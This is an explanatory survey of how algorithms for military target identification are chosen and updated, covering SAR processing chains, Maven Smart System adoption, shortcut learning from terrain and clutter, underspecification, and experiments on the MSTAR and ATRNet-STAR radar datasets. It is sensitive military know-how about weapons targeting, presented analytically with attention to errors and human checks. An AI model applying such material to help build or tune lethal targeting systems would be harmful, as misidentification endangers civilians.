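# Choosing and updating algorithms for military target identification

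## What a target-identification algorithm is, and when it is chosen or changed

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to a class, such as "tank", or a type, such as "T-72". Armed forces run it on radar, infrared, optical and laser-ranging data, aboard drones and missiles and in the command software that staffs use to draw up target lists. Throughout the life of such a system, people must decide which algorithm to build it on and whether to accept each later change. Either decision can go wrong because the algorithm is too weak for the task, or because it has learned a pattern that was present with the target in training but will not be in the field.

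### From sensor data to a named target

Much of the open research on ATR uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), in which a moving radar combines many echoes into one image. SAR can map the ground at night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classic processing chain to a system proposed in 1993 by Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. The first stage, pre-screening, quickly scans a large scene, discards ground that clearly holds no target and passes on small regions that might. The second, discrimination, examines those regions more closely and removes false alarms caused by clutter, the radar return from the ground and objects around the target. The third, classification, extracts features from the remaining regions, such as the layout of the strongest reflecting points, and assigns each region a category.

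The first two stages together are now called "detection". Identification is the most specific form of classification. It determines an object's model, as when software tells a Boeing 737 from an Airbus A330, or even which individual object it is.

Detection and classification both use a threshold to turn a measurement into a decision. In the standard radar detector, the constant-false-alarm-rate detector, the software estimates the average brightness μ of the cells around a pixel and declares a detection when the pixel's brightness exceeds α × μ. The engineer derives the factor α from the false-alarm rate the user will tolerate. The threshold rises automatically over bright clutter because it is proportional to μ.

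A neural-network classifier computes a raw score z for each of the N classes on its list. It usually converts these into positive numbers that sum to one:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(N))]

The largest p is the confidence score. Suppose that for one image the values are 0.80 for "T-72", 0.18 for "T-62" and 0.02 for "truck". With the same image and model, the system reports a T-72 if the threshold is 0.7, but if the threshold is 0.9 it reports no type and an analyst has to look at the image. A score of 0.80 means that the label is right four times in five only if the model is well calibrated, which means that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

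### Who acts on the result

Once an algorithm has labelled an object, a person or a machine acts on the label. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, define an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. A decision support system gives information to a person, who makes the targeting decision. It may flag objects in a video feed, forecast troop movements or nominate targets. Autonomous weapons are used only in the attack phase of the targeting cycle, whereas decision support systems can also help build target lists beforehand and assess damage afterwards.

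An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank will attack it unless something intervenes. When a decision support system makes the same error, harm follows only if a person believes the label and acts on it. This human check is a safeguard, but a weak one where operators trust the machine's output over their own judgement, which researchers call automation bias.

A single system can also switch between the two kinds. Blanchard and Bruun's example is the US Patriot air-defence missile system. In manual mode, the operator engages the target that the system has selected, and in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it automatically. An algorithm that was good enough to advise an operator may therefore be switched to firing by itself. In both kinds of system, developers make some targeting decisions long before deployment, when they settle the generalised target types during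 design.

Maven Smart System, the US military's main decision-support software, is now used on a large scale. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) describes a government-owned, contractor-operated platform from Palantir that combines object detection in drone video and satellite images with troop records, logistics and other data, so ATR is one component among several. The whole Marine Corps has had access since 1 October 2026. Pentagon officials quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. They also credited Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*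 (Terrill, 2026) reports that officials gave a figure of more than 2,000 targets for the first 96 hours, which is about one every three minutes. These are officials' own counts, and none of them measures accuracy. The user numbers also include people who never handle a target, because Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, as *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports. NATO and Ukrainian forces use the system too, according to Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir*, and late in 2026 Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million for all branches of its forces. The Polish ministry promises that an authorised human will always keep the decision to act, but it has not published the contract, as Clubic's *Alors que l'Europe cherche des alternatives souveraines, la Pologne mise sur Palantir* points out.

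### From stored signatures to foundation models

In the Second World War, radar operators told bombers from fighters by the sound of the returned signal. Automation began with physical and statistical models, which researchers developed from the 1970s to describe how radar waves scatter off metal and how clutter fluctuates. These models led to reliable detectors but offered little help in telling one vehicle from another.

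From the 1990s, engineers designed the distinguishing features by hand. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, describe the usual procedure, in which the software encodes a new image as a set of features, such as outlines or scattering points, and matches them against a reference library of templates of known targets. The standard test dataset is MSTAR, a US collection of 14,557 radar images of ten vehicle types. It was released in 1996, and researchers still test new methods on it.

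During the 2010s, features learned by neural networks replaced those designed by hand. An engineer supplied labelled images, and training adjusted the network's weights until its outputs matched the labels. Results on the MSTAR benchmark rose until it neared saturation. Trained networks are harder to inspect than stored templates and matching rules, because their criteria are encoded in weights that an engineer cannot simply read.

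The current stage adds foundation models. In *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the term for a model that has learned from large and diverse datasets, provides transferable representations and can be adapted to several tasks; they set no minimum size. They rated 116 such models with some relevance to SAR, of which 76 handle images alone and 40 link images to language. Some of the 116 were trained without any radar images. A developer who starts from one of these models inherits the original team's choices, often about data that nobody outside that team can examine.

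### What the choice of a base algorithm settles

The base algorithm is the model design, any pretrained weights and the training method on which developers build a target-identification system. Choosing it involves several narrower decisions, some of which are hard to reverse.

Developers first design the model by choosing the type of network, its size, and whether one network will both detect and classify targets. Hardware often limits these choices because satellites and drones have little memory, computing power and electricity to spare, so the model that performs best in the laboratory may not run on them.

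Labelled radar images are scarce and expensive, so developers commonly start from weights trained on ordinary photographs and then adapt them. Zhou and colleagues accept that this reduces the data needed but warn that features learned from photographs may not capture how targets scatter radar waves. A model whose description mentions SAR may still have been pretrained mostly on optical images. Chen and colleagues argue that such a model may treat radar as only an auxiliary signal, and they ask developers to report the proportion of SAR data. A buyer would also want to know whether the pretraining data overlapped with the images later used for testing, since an overlap can distort the test.

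Training data determine which targets the model can name and under which operating conditions: the sensor, viewing angle, terrain, weather, target variants and enemy behaviour. Radar is unusually sensitive to viewing angle, since even a small change can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly. In the standard MSTAR exercise, researchers train on images taken at 17° below the horizontal and test at 15°. Harder versions test at 30° and 45°, or on vehicle variants absent from training. Newer datasets are broader; ATRNet-STAR, a Chinese dataset from 2026, has 194,324 images of 40 vehicle types.

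Input resolution limits how well an algorithm can identify targets, because training cannot recover detail that the sensor never recorded. MSTAR images have a resolution of about 0.3 metres, so a vehicle seven metres long spans about 23 resolution cells. At three metres, a resolution found in some satellite datasets, the same vehicle spans two or three. Shrinking an image to fit a network's input has a similar effect, since training cannot recover the detail lost in resizing either.

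The last decision is whether to let the system label an object "unknown". A classifier with a closed list divides its confidence among the classes on that list, whatever the image shows, so one trained on ten types of military vehicle cannot label an ambulance correctly. The alternative is open-set recognition. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) defines this task for identifying drones by their radio signals. The classifier must correctly label every sample from the known classes 1 to N and assign everything else to one additional class, "unknown".

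A simple way to avoid mislabelling unfamiliar objects is to reject any label whose confidence falls below a threshold. This method assumes that unfamiliar objects produce low confidence, but *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that some images produce high confidence regardless. The assumption is weakest for objects that resemble a known class. In tests on bird photographs, *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) found that a classifier built on a strong pretrained model wrongly accepted 16.3% of unknown samples overall, but 44.2% of those on which its confidence was at least 0.9. The rates will differ for vehicles, but the same difficulty arises when a civilian lorry looks like a military one.

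### The life cycle and the kinds of update

Armed forces divide a system's life in different ways, but the following order covers the usual phases.

| Phase | What happens | What it settles about the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The armed force states what the system must find, where, and how reliably | Target list, operating conditions, tolerable errors |
| Data collection | Teams gather and label sensor data | What the model can learn, and which backgrounds accompany which targets |
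| Selection and training | Developers choose a base algorithm and train it | Model design, weights, first thresholds |
| Developmental test | Engineers check the system against its specification under controlled conditions | Whether the design does what the contract demands |
| Operational test | Typical users work with the system in realistic conditions | Whether it suits its intended use |
| Fielding | The armed force issues a version to units | Permitted modes and limits of use |
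| Monitoring | Operators and analysts compare the outputs with what was really there | Evidence of errors and of changed conditions |
| Update | Developers alter the system and the force accepts the change | A new version |
| Retirement | The force withdraws the system | The end of support |

An update is any change to a fielded system's model, weights, thresholds, reference library or sensor processing. Developers may retrain the existing network on images from a new theatre, which changes its weights but not its design. They may also replace the network, which means choosing a base algorithm again. Other updates look minor, such as when an operator lowers a threshold because the system misses too many targets, or an intelligence unit adds a new vehicle's signature to the library. A radar manufacturer may also revise the software that forms the image, so that an unchanged classifier receives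 images unlike those it was trained on.

A frozen model keeps the same weights during use and can be replaced only by a deliberate update. Conditions may change while it is in use. If the enemy adds armour or camouflage, or the unit moves from desert to forest, the model faces a distribution shift, a difference between the data it learned from and the data it now receives. This is the main argument for updating. Some forces already treat updates as routine. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said of Maven in September 2026 that "we're developing those algorithms, we're pushing them out". In the remarks Harper quotes, Stanley does not say how often this happens or what tests come before each release.

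### Two failures with different remedies

A developer might take a model trained only on optical images and adapt it, with a small radar dataset, to distinguish types of tank. Chen and colleagues warn that such models may confuse an object's visual appearance with its radar scattering, and may misread why parts of an image are bright or dark. The adapted model may well find vehicles but mix up the types, because its base model is too weak to represent the differences between them. In a test that includes similar types, the problem will usually show up as errors concentrated between those types.

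An excellent score can hide the other failure. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list as a major flaw of MSTAR that the background correlates so strongly with the target class that algorithms can reach high recognition rates with the target absent from the scene. The terrain is a spurious pattern, a feature that goes with a class in the training data but is not part of the target. If the test images come from the same collection, they contain the same terrain, so the score stays high even though the algorithm may fail when the vehicle is somewhere else.

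The remedy for a weak base is to use weights pretrained on radar data, a more capable network, or a sensor with finer resolution. If none of these is available, the force can accept a less specific label, such as "tracked vehicle" instead of "T-72". More training images of the same kind will probably help little if the input lacks the necessary detail.

A spurious pattern calls for changes to the data and the tests. Developers can photograph every vehicle type on many kinds of ground, and several types on the same ground, or they can mask the background during training. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf observe that cropping helps only in part, because the remaining patch may still contain some background. Using a larger network does not remove the cause, because the terrain still predicts the label. The two failures can occur together, because when a model cannot make out the vehicle clearly,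 the ground beneath it may be the most informative part of the picture.

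## Why an algorithm can score well for the wrong reason

A neural network learns to classify by reducing a number called the loss. For each training image, the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is almost zero when p is close to 1 and rises to 2.3 when p is 0.1. Training software calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the average loss, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many thousands of times. The calculation uses pixels and labels, but no information about which pixels show the vehicle. If grass separates the classes as well as the turret does, weights that respond to grass will lower the loss just as much.

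Developers normally check a trained network on a test set, a random share of the images that they kept out of training. A network that has memorised individual images will fail this check, but one that relies on grass can pass it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the training distribution but fails on data that differ systematically from it. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but did no better than random guessing when the positions changed. At least three rules, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), would have scored well on any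 test with the original layout, so such a test could not show which rule the network had learned.

### Terrain against shape

Suppose a force wants to distinguish two equally common vehicle types, A and B. In the images it has collected, 95% of type A vehicles are on grass and 95% of type B vehicles are on sand. An algorithm that uses only the vehicle's shape is right 85% of the time for either type, on any terrain.

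The cues conflict when, for example, a vehicle shaped like type A stands on sand. Bayes' rule weighs them by comparing odds. Sand favours type B by 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. The shape favours type A by 0.85 to 0.15, or 17 to 3. The combined odds in favour of type B are

19 ÷ (17/3) = 57/17 ≈ 3.4 to 1,

which is a probability of 77%. A vehicle shaped like type B on grass gives the same odds in favour of type A. The most accurate classifier for these data therefore follows the terrain whenever the cues conflict, and since the choice is obvious when they agree, it always gives the answer that terrain alone would give.

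| Conditions in use | Classifier that follows terrain | Classifier that uses shape only |
|---|---|---|
| As in training: 95% of each type on its usual ground | 95% | 85% |
| Terrain uninformative: each type equally often on grass and sand | 50% | 85% |
| Link reversed: 90% of each type on the other's usual ground | 10% | 85% |

A developer who compares the two models on a test set from the same collection will see that the shape-only model scores 85% against the other's 95%, and will reject it. This is a mistake even if the link between vehicle and terrain only weakens, because terrain becomes a worse guide than shape once fewer than 85% of vehicles stand on their usual ground. Hughes, a legal scholar who examined deep learning for target recognition, warns that an algorithm can seem to function as intended when it does not.

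The average score hides the problem, but breaking it down by terrain may reveal it. Out of 1,000 test images, about 50 will show a vehicle on unusual ground. The terrain-following classifier gets all 50 wrong, while the shape-only one gets about 42 right. To find this difference, the tester has to suspect that terrain matters and record it for each image. The collection also has to contain exceptions, which the stars and moons example did not.

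Real datasets can show the same conflict between test score and field performance. Earlier studies had often found that models with higher test accuracy also did better on shifted data, and Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, accept that this is typical of mild shifts. They retrained the last layer of a network many times on Camelyon17, a medical-image benchmark, varying the random seed and the number of passes through the data. In nearly all groups of comparable models, those with higher test accuracy tended to do worse on the shifted images. Four of five other datasets showed this pattern to some extent, including Waterbirds, in which a land or water background usually goes with the type of bird. They argue that earlier studies missed the pattern partly because those studies compared too narrow a range of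 models. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, add that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the relationship negative, which matters when analysts label images in a hurry.

Removing a spurious pattern can lower test accuracy. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) measured this in preference learning, where a model learns which of two options is better. Training examples chosen to weaken the spurious features lowered accuracy on the original distribution from 86.0% to 84.2%. On test data where those features carried no information, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 81.1%. Ranking contract bidders by average test score would penalise the more robust model.

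### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, would class the terrain example as a structural failure. The best classifier for the training data has to use the spurious pattern, so two identically trained models should share the defect. The researchers argue that many failures come instead from underspecification, which means that many different models meet the goal of training equally well. If shape identified the type perfectly, and every type A stood on grass and every type B on sand, a shape-based model and a terrain-based model would both score 100%. Incidental choices, such as the random numbers from which the weights start, can decide which model the developer gets.

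D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet photograph collection, changing only the random seed. Average test accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Test accuracy did not reliably predict which copies would score higher on the pixelated images.

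They repeated the exercise with 30 models that all started from the same weights, pretrained on a much larger photograph collection. These models were more accurate throughout, at 86.2% on the standard test, but when the images lost most of their contrast the standard deviation again rose from 0.1 points to 1.9. Pretraining improved overall performance but left much of the variation between copies. Because these experiments used photographs with synthetic damage, they are evidence of hidden differences between models, not of reliance on any particular spurious pattern. They do suggest that a developer adapting a foundation model could run a simple check by training several copies and comparing them under changed conditions. If the copies all fail in the same way, the data probably favour the wrong feature, whereas if they diverge, the training has not determined which features a model will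 use.

### Why training favours the easier feature

In an intermediate case, shape always indicates the right label and terrain usually does. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that ordinary training may still produce a model that relies on a shortcut such as terrain, even when the model could reach zero loss by using shape alone. In their artificial data, one feature always gave the correct label, and a shortcut, numerically ten times as strong, agreed with the label 90% of the time. The other 298 features were noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but scored below 40% on new data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

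The explanation depends on the margin, which is how far an example's score lies on the correct side of the boundary between classes. Prolonged training pushes a linear model towards the smallest weights that give every example a minimum margin. Because the shortcut is numerically strong, a small weight on it gives most examples a large margin. The model can bring the few exceptions up to the minimum by using their noise features, which amounts to memorising them. This combination needs smaller weights than relying mainly on the dependable feature. The proof requires a strong enough shortcut and exceptions that make up less than a tenth of the data, but it does not require more parameters than examples.

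Puli and colleagues then replaced the loss with versions that push all margins towards the same value. In the linear case, they prove that a model with equal margins uses only the dependable feature. In experiments on images and text, the new losses reduced reliance on shortcuts without training labels that marked them. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports a benefit from making larger adjustments to the weights at each training step. The training method is part of the base algorithm, so the choice of base algorithm can affect whether a spurious pattern in the data ends up in the model.

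Newer theory describes the order in which a network learns. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a small non-linear network on a task where the correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input predicts it alone. A third input, the shortcut, usually matches the label. The network learns the shortcut first, at an exponential rate. Once it classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, those examples contribute little to further adjustments, and the network makes no more progress on the true feature, the difference between the first two inputs. When exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut holds and zero where it fails. This happens even with enough training examples to learn the true feature if there were no shortcut.

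If exceptions instead make up a fixed share λ of the data, simulations and a simplified calculation for a single neuron suggest that the true feature eventually overtakes the shortcut. In that calculation its growth rate is

R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) ln[(1 − λ)/λ].

This gives 0.28 when 5% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so learning is about three times slower with one-fifth as many exceptions. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary, and in their simulations the network keeps the shortcut alongside the true feature. Longer training isn't a reliable fix either. Teney and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy on shifted data can peak and then fall as a model fits its training distribution more closely.

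### When the model is too weak

The shape-only algorithm was wrong 15% of the time. One possible reason is limited capacity, meaning the model cannot represent the rule that separates the types. Suppose type A has either a front turret with a short barrel or a rear turret with a long one, and type B has the two other pairings. A linear model gives each feature a separate weight and adds up the results, so it can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. If all four are equally common, its accuracy cannot exceed 75%, however many images the developer adds. LaBonte and Muthukumar study the same problem, which a network of four neurons can solve exactly. But if the sensor is too coarse to show the barrel, no model can do better than 50%, because front and rear turrets are equally common in both types.

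An underfit model usually makes many errors even on its own training images. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) advises against reading too much into apparent shortcuts in such a model. In dog-breed classifiers that performed poorly, the errors often came from underfitting or confusion between similar breeds. By contrast, two accurate models that detected glasses in pictures of faces relied on different features and had different spurious patterns.

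A stronger model can rely less on a spurious pattern. In the terrain example, a network that read shape correctly 97% of the time would provide odds of about 32 to 1, which outweigh the terrain's 19 to 1. The best classifier would then follow the vehicle's shape when the two conflicted. Puli and colleagues' result suggests that training may not find that classifier, but following the shape would no longer lower the test score.

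Even a model with enough capacity may rely on the wrong kind of evidence because of its inductive bias, the assumptions that make some patterns easier for it to learn than others. Geirhos and colleagues trace this bias to the architecture, training data, loss and optimisation method. For example, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have used position to separate the stars from the moons.

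The best-known claim about inductive bias in vision is that convolutional networks prefer texture to shape. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate it with a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, which standard networks label as an elephant. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that such pictures also spread the false texture across the background, which exaggerates its influence. They instead suppressed one cue at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy after they smoothed away texture, but only 28% after they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% in the second test, and a ResNet-50 with a more modern training recipe kept 62%, so the weakness depended heavily on training. Models for remote sensing relied more on texture than models for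 everyday photographs, so a buyer of software for overhead imagery still has reason to test for texture bias.

Another limitation is that the algorithm must choose from a fixed list of classes. The formula that converts raw scores into confidence uses only the differences between them, so high confidence means only that the other classes fit less well. For two classes, scores of 2 and 0 give the first class a confidence of 0.88, and so do scores of −8 and −10. An object that resembles neither class can therefore receive the same confidence as a clear example. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that label an abstract pattern as a guitar with high certainty.

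Calibration is separate from accuracy. Engineers can often correct a model that is overconfident throughout by dividing all its raw scores by a constant chosen on held-out images, which changes its confidence but not its labels. The correction remains valid only while conditions resemble those in the held-out images, as the terrain example shows. A classifier that combined both cues by Bayes' rule would be perfectly calibrated on the original data, with 99% confidence when the cues agreed and 77% when they conflicted. If terrain became uninformative, the classifier would be right 85% of the time when the cues agreed and 15% when they conflicted. In the same conditions, a model that had learned only terrain would have 95% confidence in every answer but be right half the time, so no confidence threshold could separate its good answers from its bad ones.

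D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in software that detects eye disease. Two models that differed only in the random seed of their final training had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data, but markedly different calibration on a fifth. Software meant to flag unfamiliar inputs may not help either. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), which deals mainly with errors in language models, notes that many such detectors fail when there is a strong shortcut, because the model remains confident in its wrong answer.

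### Would better data cure it?

A data failure occurs when the training images favour the wrong feature or leave open which feature the model should use. A model failure occurs when the model cannot use, or cannot express, the right answer even with suitable images. A developer can tell them apart by changing either the data or the model and holding the other constant.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, kept the same model and changed the balance of its training data. He slightly altered the inputs to a trained network and treated the images whose predicted labels changed as likely exceptions to the spurious pattern. Rebalancing the Waterbirds training set with these images raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 57.3% to 80.8%. With true labels for every combination, the figure was 85.8%. Much of the failure therefore came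 from the data, and the improvement did not require new photographs. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, instead kept the same MSTAR radar images and gave one network pretrained weights, which raised its test accuracy from 55% to 98%.

| Failure | Would better data cure it? | Would a different model cure it? |
|---|---|---|
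| The data favour a spurious pattern | Yes, if enough images break the link | Sometimes, if it reads the target more reliably |
| The training is underspecified | Yes, if the images separate the competing features | Sometimes, if its design rules out the wrong feature |
| Too little capacity | No | Yes |
| Too little resolution | Only data from a finer sensor | No |
| Preference for texture | In part, through altered training images | Often, including the same design with a new training recipe |
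| Forced choice | Only for object types that developers add to the list | Yes, if it can answer "unknown" |
| Poor calibration | Yes, if held-out images match conditions in use | Not reliably |

### When more data is enough

A larger dataset will not by itself remove these problems. A million images with the proportions of the terrain example would only give a more precise estimate of the same 19-to-1 odds. Geirhos and colleagues observe that shortcut opportunities persist in datasets orders of magnitude larger. More recently, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes reliance on spurious features as common across benchmarks, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that neither scaling nor simple fine-tuning easily resolves it.

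Adding more varied images is a better answer, provided that they break the link between vehicle and terrain. If 90% of vehicles in the new images stand on their usual ground, terrain remains the stronger cue however many images the force adds. If terrain is uninformative in the new images, they must make up more than 22% of the combined set before shape becomes the stronger cue. If the link is reversed, with only 10% of vehicles on their usual ground, 12% is enough. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) found a similar contrast in experiments on handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label. When the researchers added a group of images with the same link between colour and label, worst-case accuracy stayed far below typical accuracy. Adding a group with the link reversed brought the two much closer.

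Even well-chosen variety covers only the conditions that someone thought to include. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) describes an earlier mathematical analysis that assumed every new setting would be a mixture of settings fixed in advance. Under that assumption, a force with images from desert, forest and snow might meet those terrains in new proportions, but not a ruined town or a new type of camouflage. In practice, an enemy has good reason to create conditions that the force's images don't cover.

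Specialised training methods have not clearly removed the need for such data. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, each covering several settings, and found that carefully run standard training performed as well as the best. They also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing among the models it produces. Applying that rule also requires examples that contradict the spurious pattern. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), scores on the images used to choose between corrected models considerably overestimated final test performance, and in one case led to a worse model being chosen. When only two of those images contradict the spurious pattern, a search through many settings can select a model that classified both correctly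 by chance.

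## Experiments that remove the vehicle or change the scene

Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf complained that an algorithm can score well on MSTAR with no target in the picture. An experimenter can test whether the background gives the answer away by blanking out the vehicle in every image and counting how often a network still names the right type. Another experiment keeps the vehicle but changes its surroundings, or the downward angle of the radar, to measure how much accuracy the network loses when conditions no longer match its training data.

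### Two public radar datasets

The US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory produced MSTAR in the 1990s with an airborne radar. Its ten vehicle types are the T-62 and T-72 tanks, four armoured carriers and scout cars (BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70), the 2S1 howitzer, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 lorry and the D7 bulldozer. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list the same serial numbers for training and testing, so the standard test shows the same vehicles again, with the radar's downward angle changed by only two degrees.

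The ground is largely the same too. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, note that most of MSTAR's public images come from one location, and *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) adds that all images of a type often share one background. In the commonly used version, only three of the ten types have images at the steeper angles of 30° and 45°, so MSTAR can't be used to test how well algorithms identify targets from a longer list at those angles.

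Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR to replace it. They flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle in China: 13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 trucks and 4 special vehicles. Because the dataset contains no military vehicles, it tests whether an algorithm can tell similar vehicles apart, not whether it can recognise a military one. The vehicles stood in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone terrain and bare soil, although only 11 of the 40 types appear in the woodland and on the bare soil. The radar was angled 15°, 30°, 45° or 60° below the horizontal. Shaya (2026) points out in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that the advertised total of 194,324 images counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. The public release has 97,375 distinct images.

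Both datasets come with official divisions into training and test images. Those that matter most here are:

| Division | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard | 3,671 at 17° | 3,203 at 15° |
| ATRNet-STAR, standard | 68,091, drawn at random | 29,284, the remainder |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scene | 19,584 on sandstone and bare soil | 77,791 in city, factory and woodland |
| ATRNet-STAR, new viewing height | 24,361 at 15° | 73,014 at 30°, 45° and 60° |

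Shaya warns that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. The random division puts such images in both the training and test sets, so a high score on ATRNet-STAR's standard test may partly reflect memorisation.

### Early studies of clutter

Researchers have known for two decades that MSTAR's backgrounds can inflate recognition scores. According to Shaya, Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005) showed that several recognition methods scored high by exploiting clutter that was identical in the training and test images, and warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions. This was before deep networks dominated the field, so the flaw lies in the data rather than in one kind of algorithm.

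Zhou, Wang, Bai and Hui (2018) trained a network on clutter alone, and it identified the vehicle type correctly more than 40% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. In the same year, Heiligers and Huizing examined a network with 97.6% accuracy, using a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influence the answer. For six of the ten types, those parts lay in the clutter. Accuracy was still 97.2% when they left only the vehicle visible, so the vehicle contained almost all the information the task needed, even though the network had relied on clutter for most types.

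In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on complete MSTAR images. They then blackened one or two of three regions in each test image (the vehicle, its radar shadow and the clutter) and ran the network again.

| Regions left visible | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 98% |
| Vehicle and clutter | 65% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
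| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
| Vehicle only | 34% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Hiding the clutter reduced accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle. With only clutter visible, the network identified 97% of the ZIL-131 lorries and 70% of the BTR-70 carriers, but none of the T-62 or T-72 tanks. The lorries and carriers account for most of the 23% average accuracy on clutter alone. Belloni and colleagues attribute the BTR-70 result to background correlation. For the ZIL-131, they also consider the possibility that the network defaults to "ZIL" when uncertain, in which case it would label every lorry correctly without using any evidence from the image.

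Another difficulty is that the network was not trained on images with blackened regions, so a drop in accuracy may mean that the hidden region mattered, or only that the image was unlike the training data. Belloni and colleagues suspect that this affected their own results, and that hiding the shadow may have done the least harm because shadows are already dark. They suggest filling the gaps with values that resemble clutter. Geng and colleagues, whose work Shaya also summarises, avoided black patches by giving the test images different clutter, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. The editing is less likely to explain that fall, because every part of the image still looked like radar data.

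### Blanking the vehicle before training

Shaya's study, a single-author preprint with public code, blanked the same region in the training images as in the test images. It measured how well a network can identify the vehicle type when it never receives the vehicle, whereas Belloni and colleagues measured how well a network trained on complete images performs when part of the image is removed. Because Shaya's network was trained on images with the blank area, a high score means that the background contains information about the type. It does not measure how much a network trained on complete images would use that information.

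The blank area was a square centred on the vehicle. The square was the same size for every vehicle within a dataset, because one fitted to each vehicle would have revealed whether it was a small car or a long truck. Shaya also adjusted the contrast of each image using only the pixels that remained visible. If he had adjusted it before removing the vehicle, a bright vehicle would have altered the brightness of its surroundings and left a trace. The network was ConvNeXt-Small, a modern convolutional network pretrained on photographs. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

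| Standard test | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the largest square covered 96 by 96 pixels of a 128-by-128 image, leaving the network only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. It still identified almost three in four vehicles. With a 64-pixel square it identified 74.9%, hardly any more, which suggests that the clues are spread through the clutter rather than concentrated at the vehicle's edge. A small network that Shaya trained from scratch reached 61.8% on the same narrow frame, so the effect does not depend on a large pretrained model.

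The ATRNet-STAR result is more surprising, because Liu and colleagues had varied the scenes and criticised MSTAR for its correlation between target and background. Varying the scenes evidently did not remove the correlation within their standard test. Shaya's whole-image score of 90.8% is below the 96.0% that Liu and colleagues report for the same family of network, because he capped the training data at 800 images per type. However, he applied the cap to all the inputs he compared.

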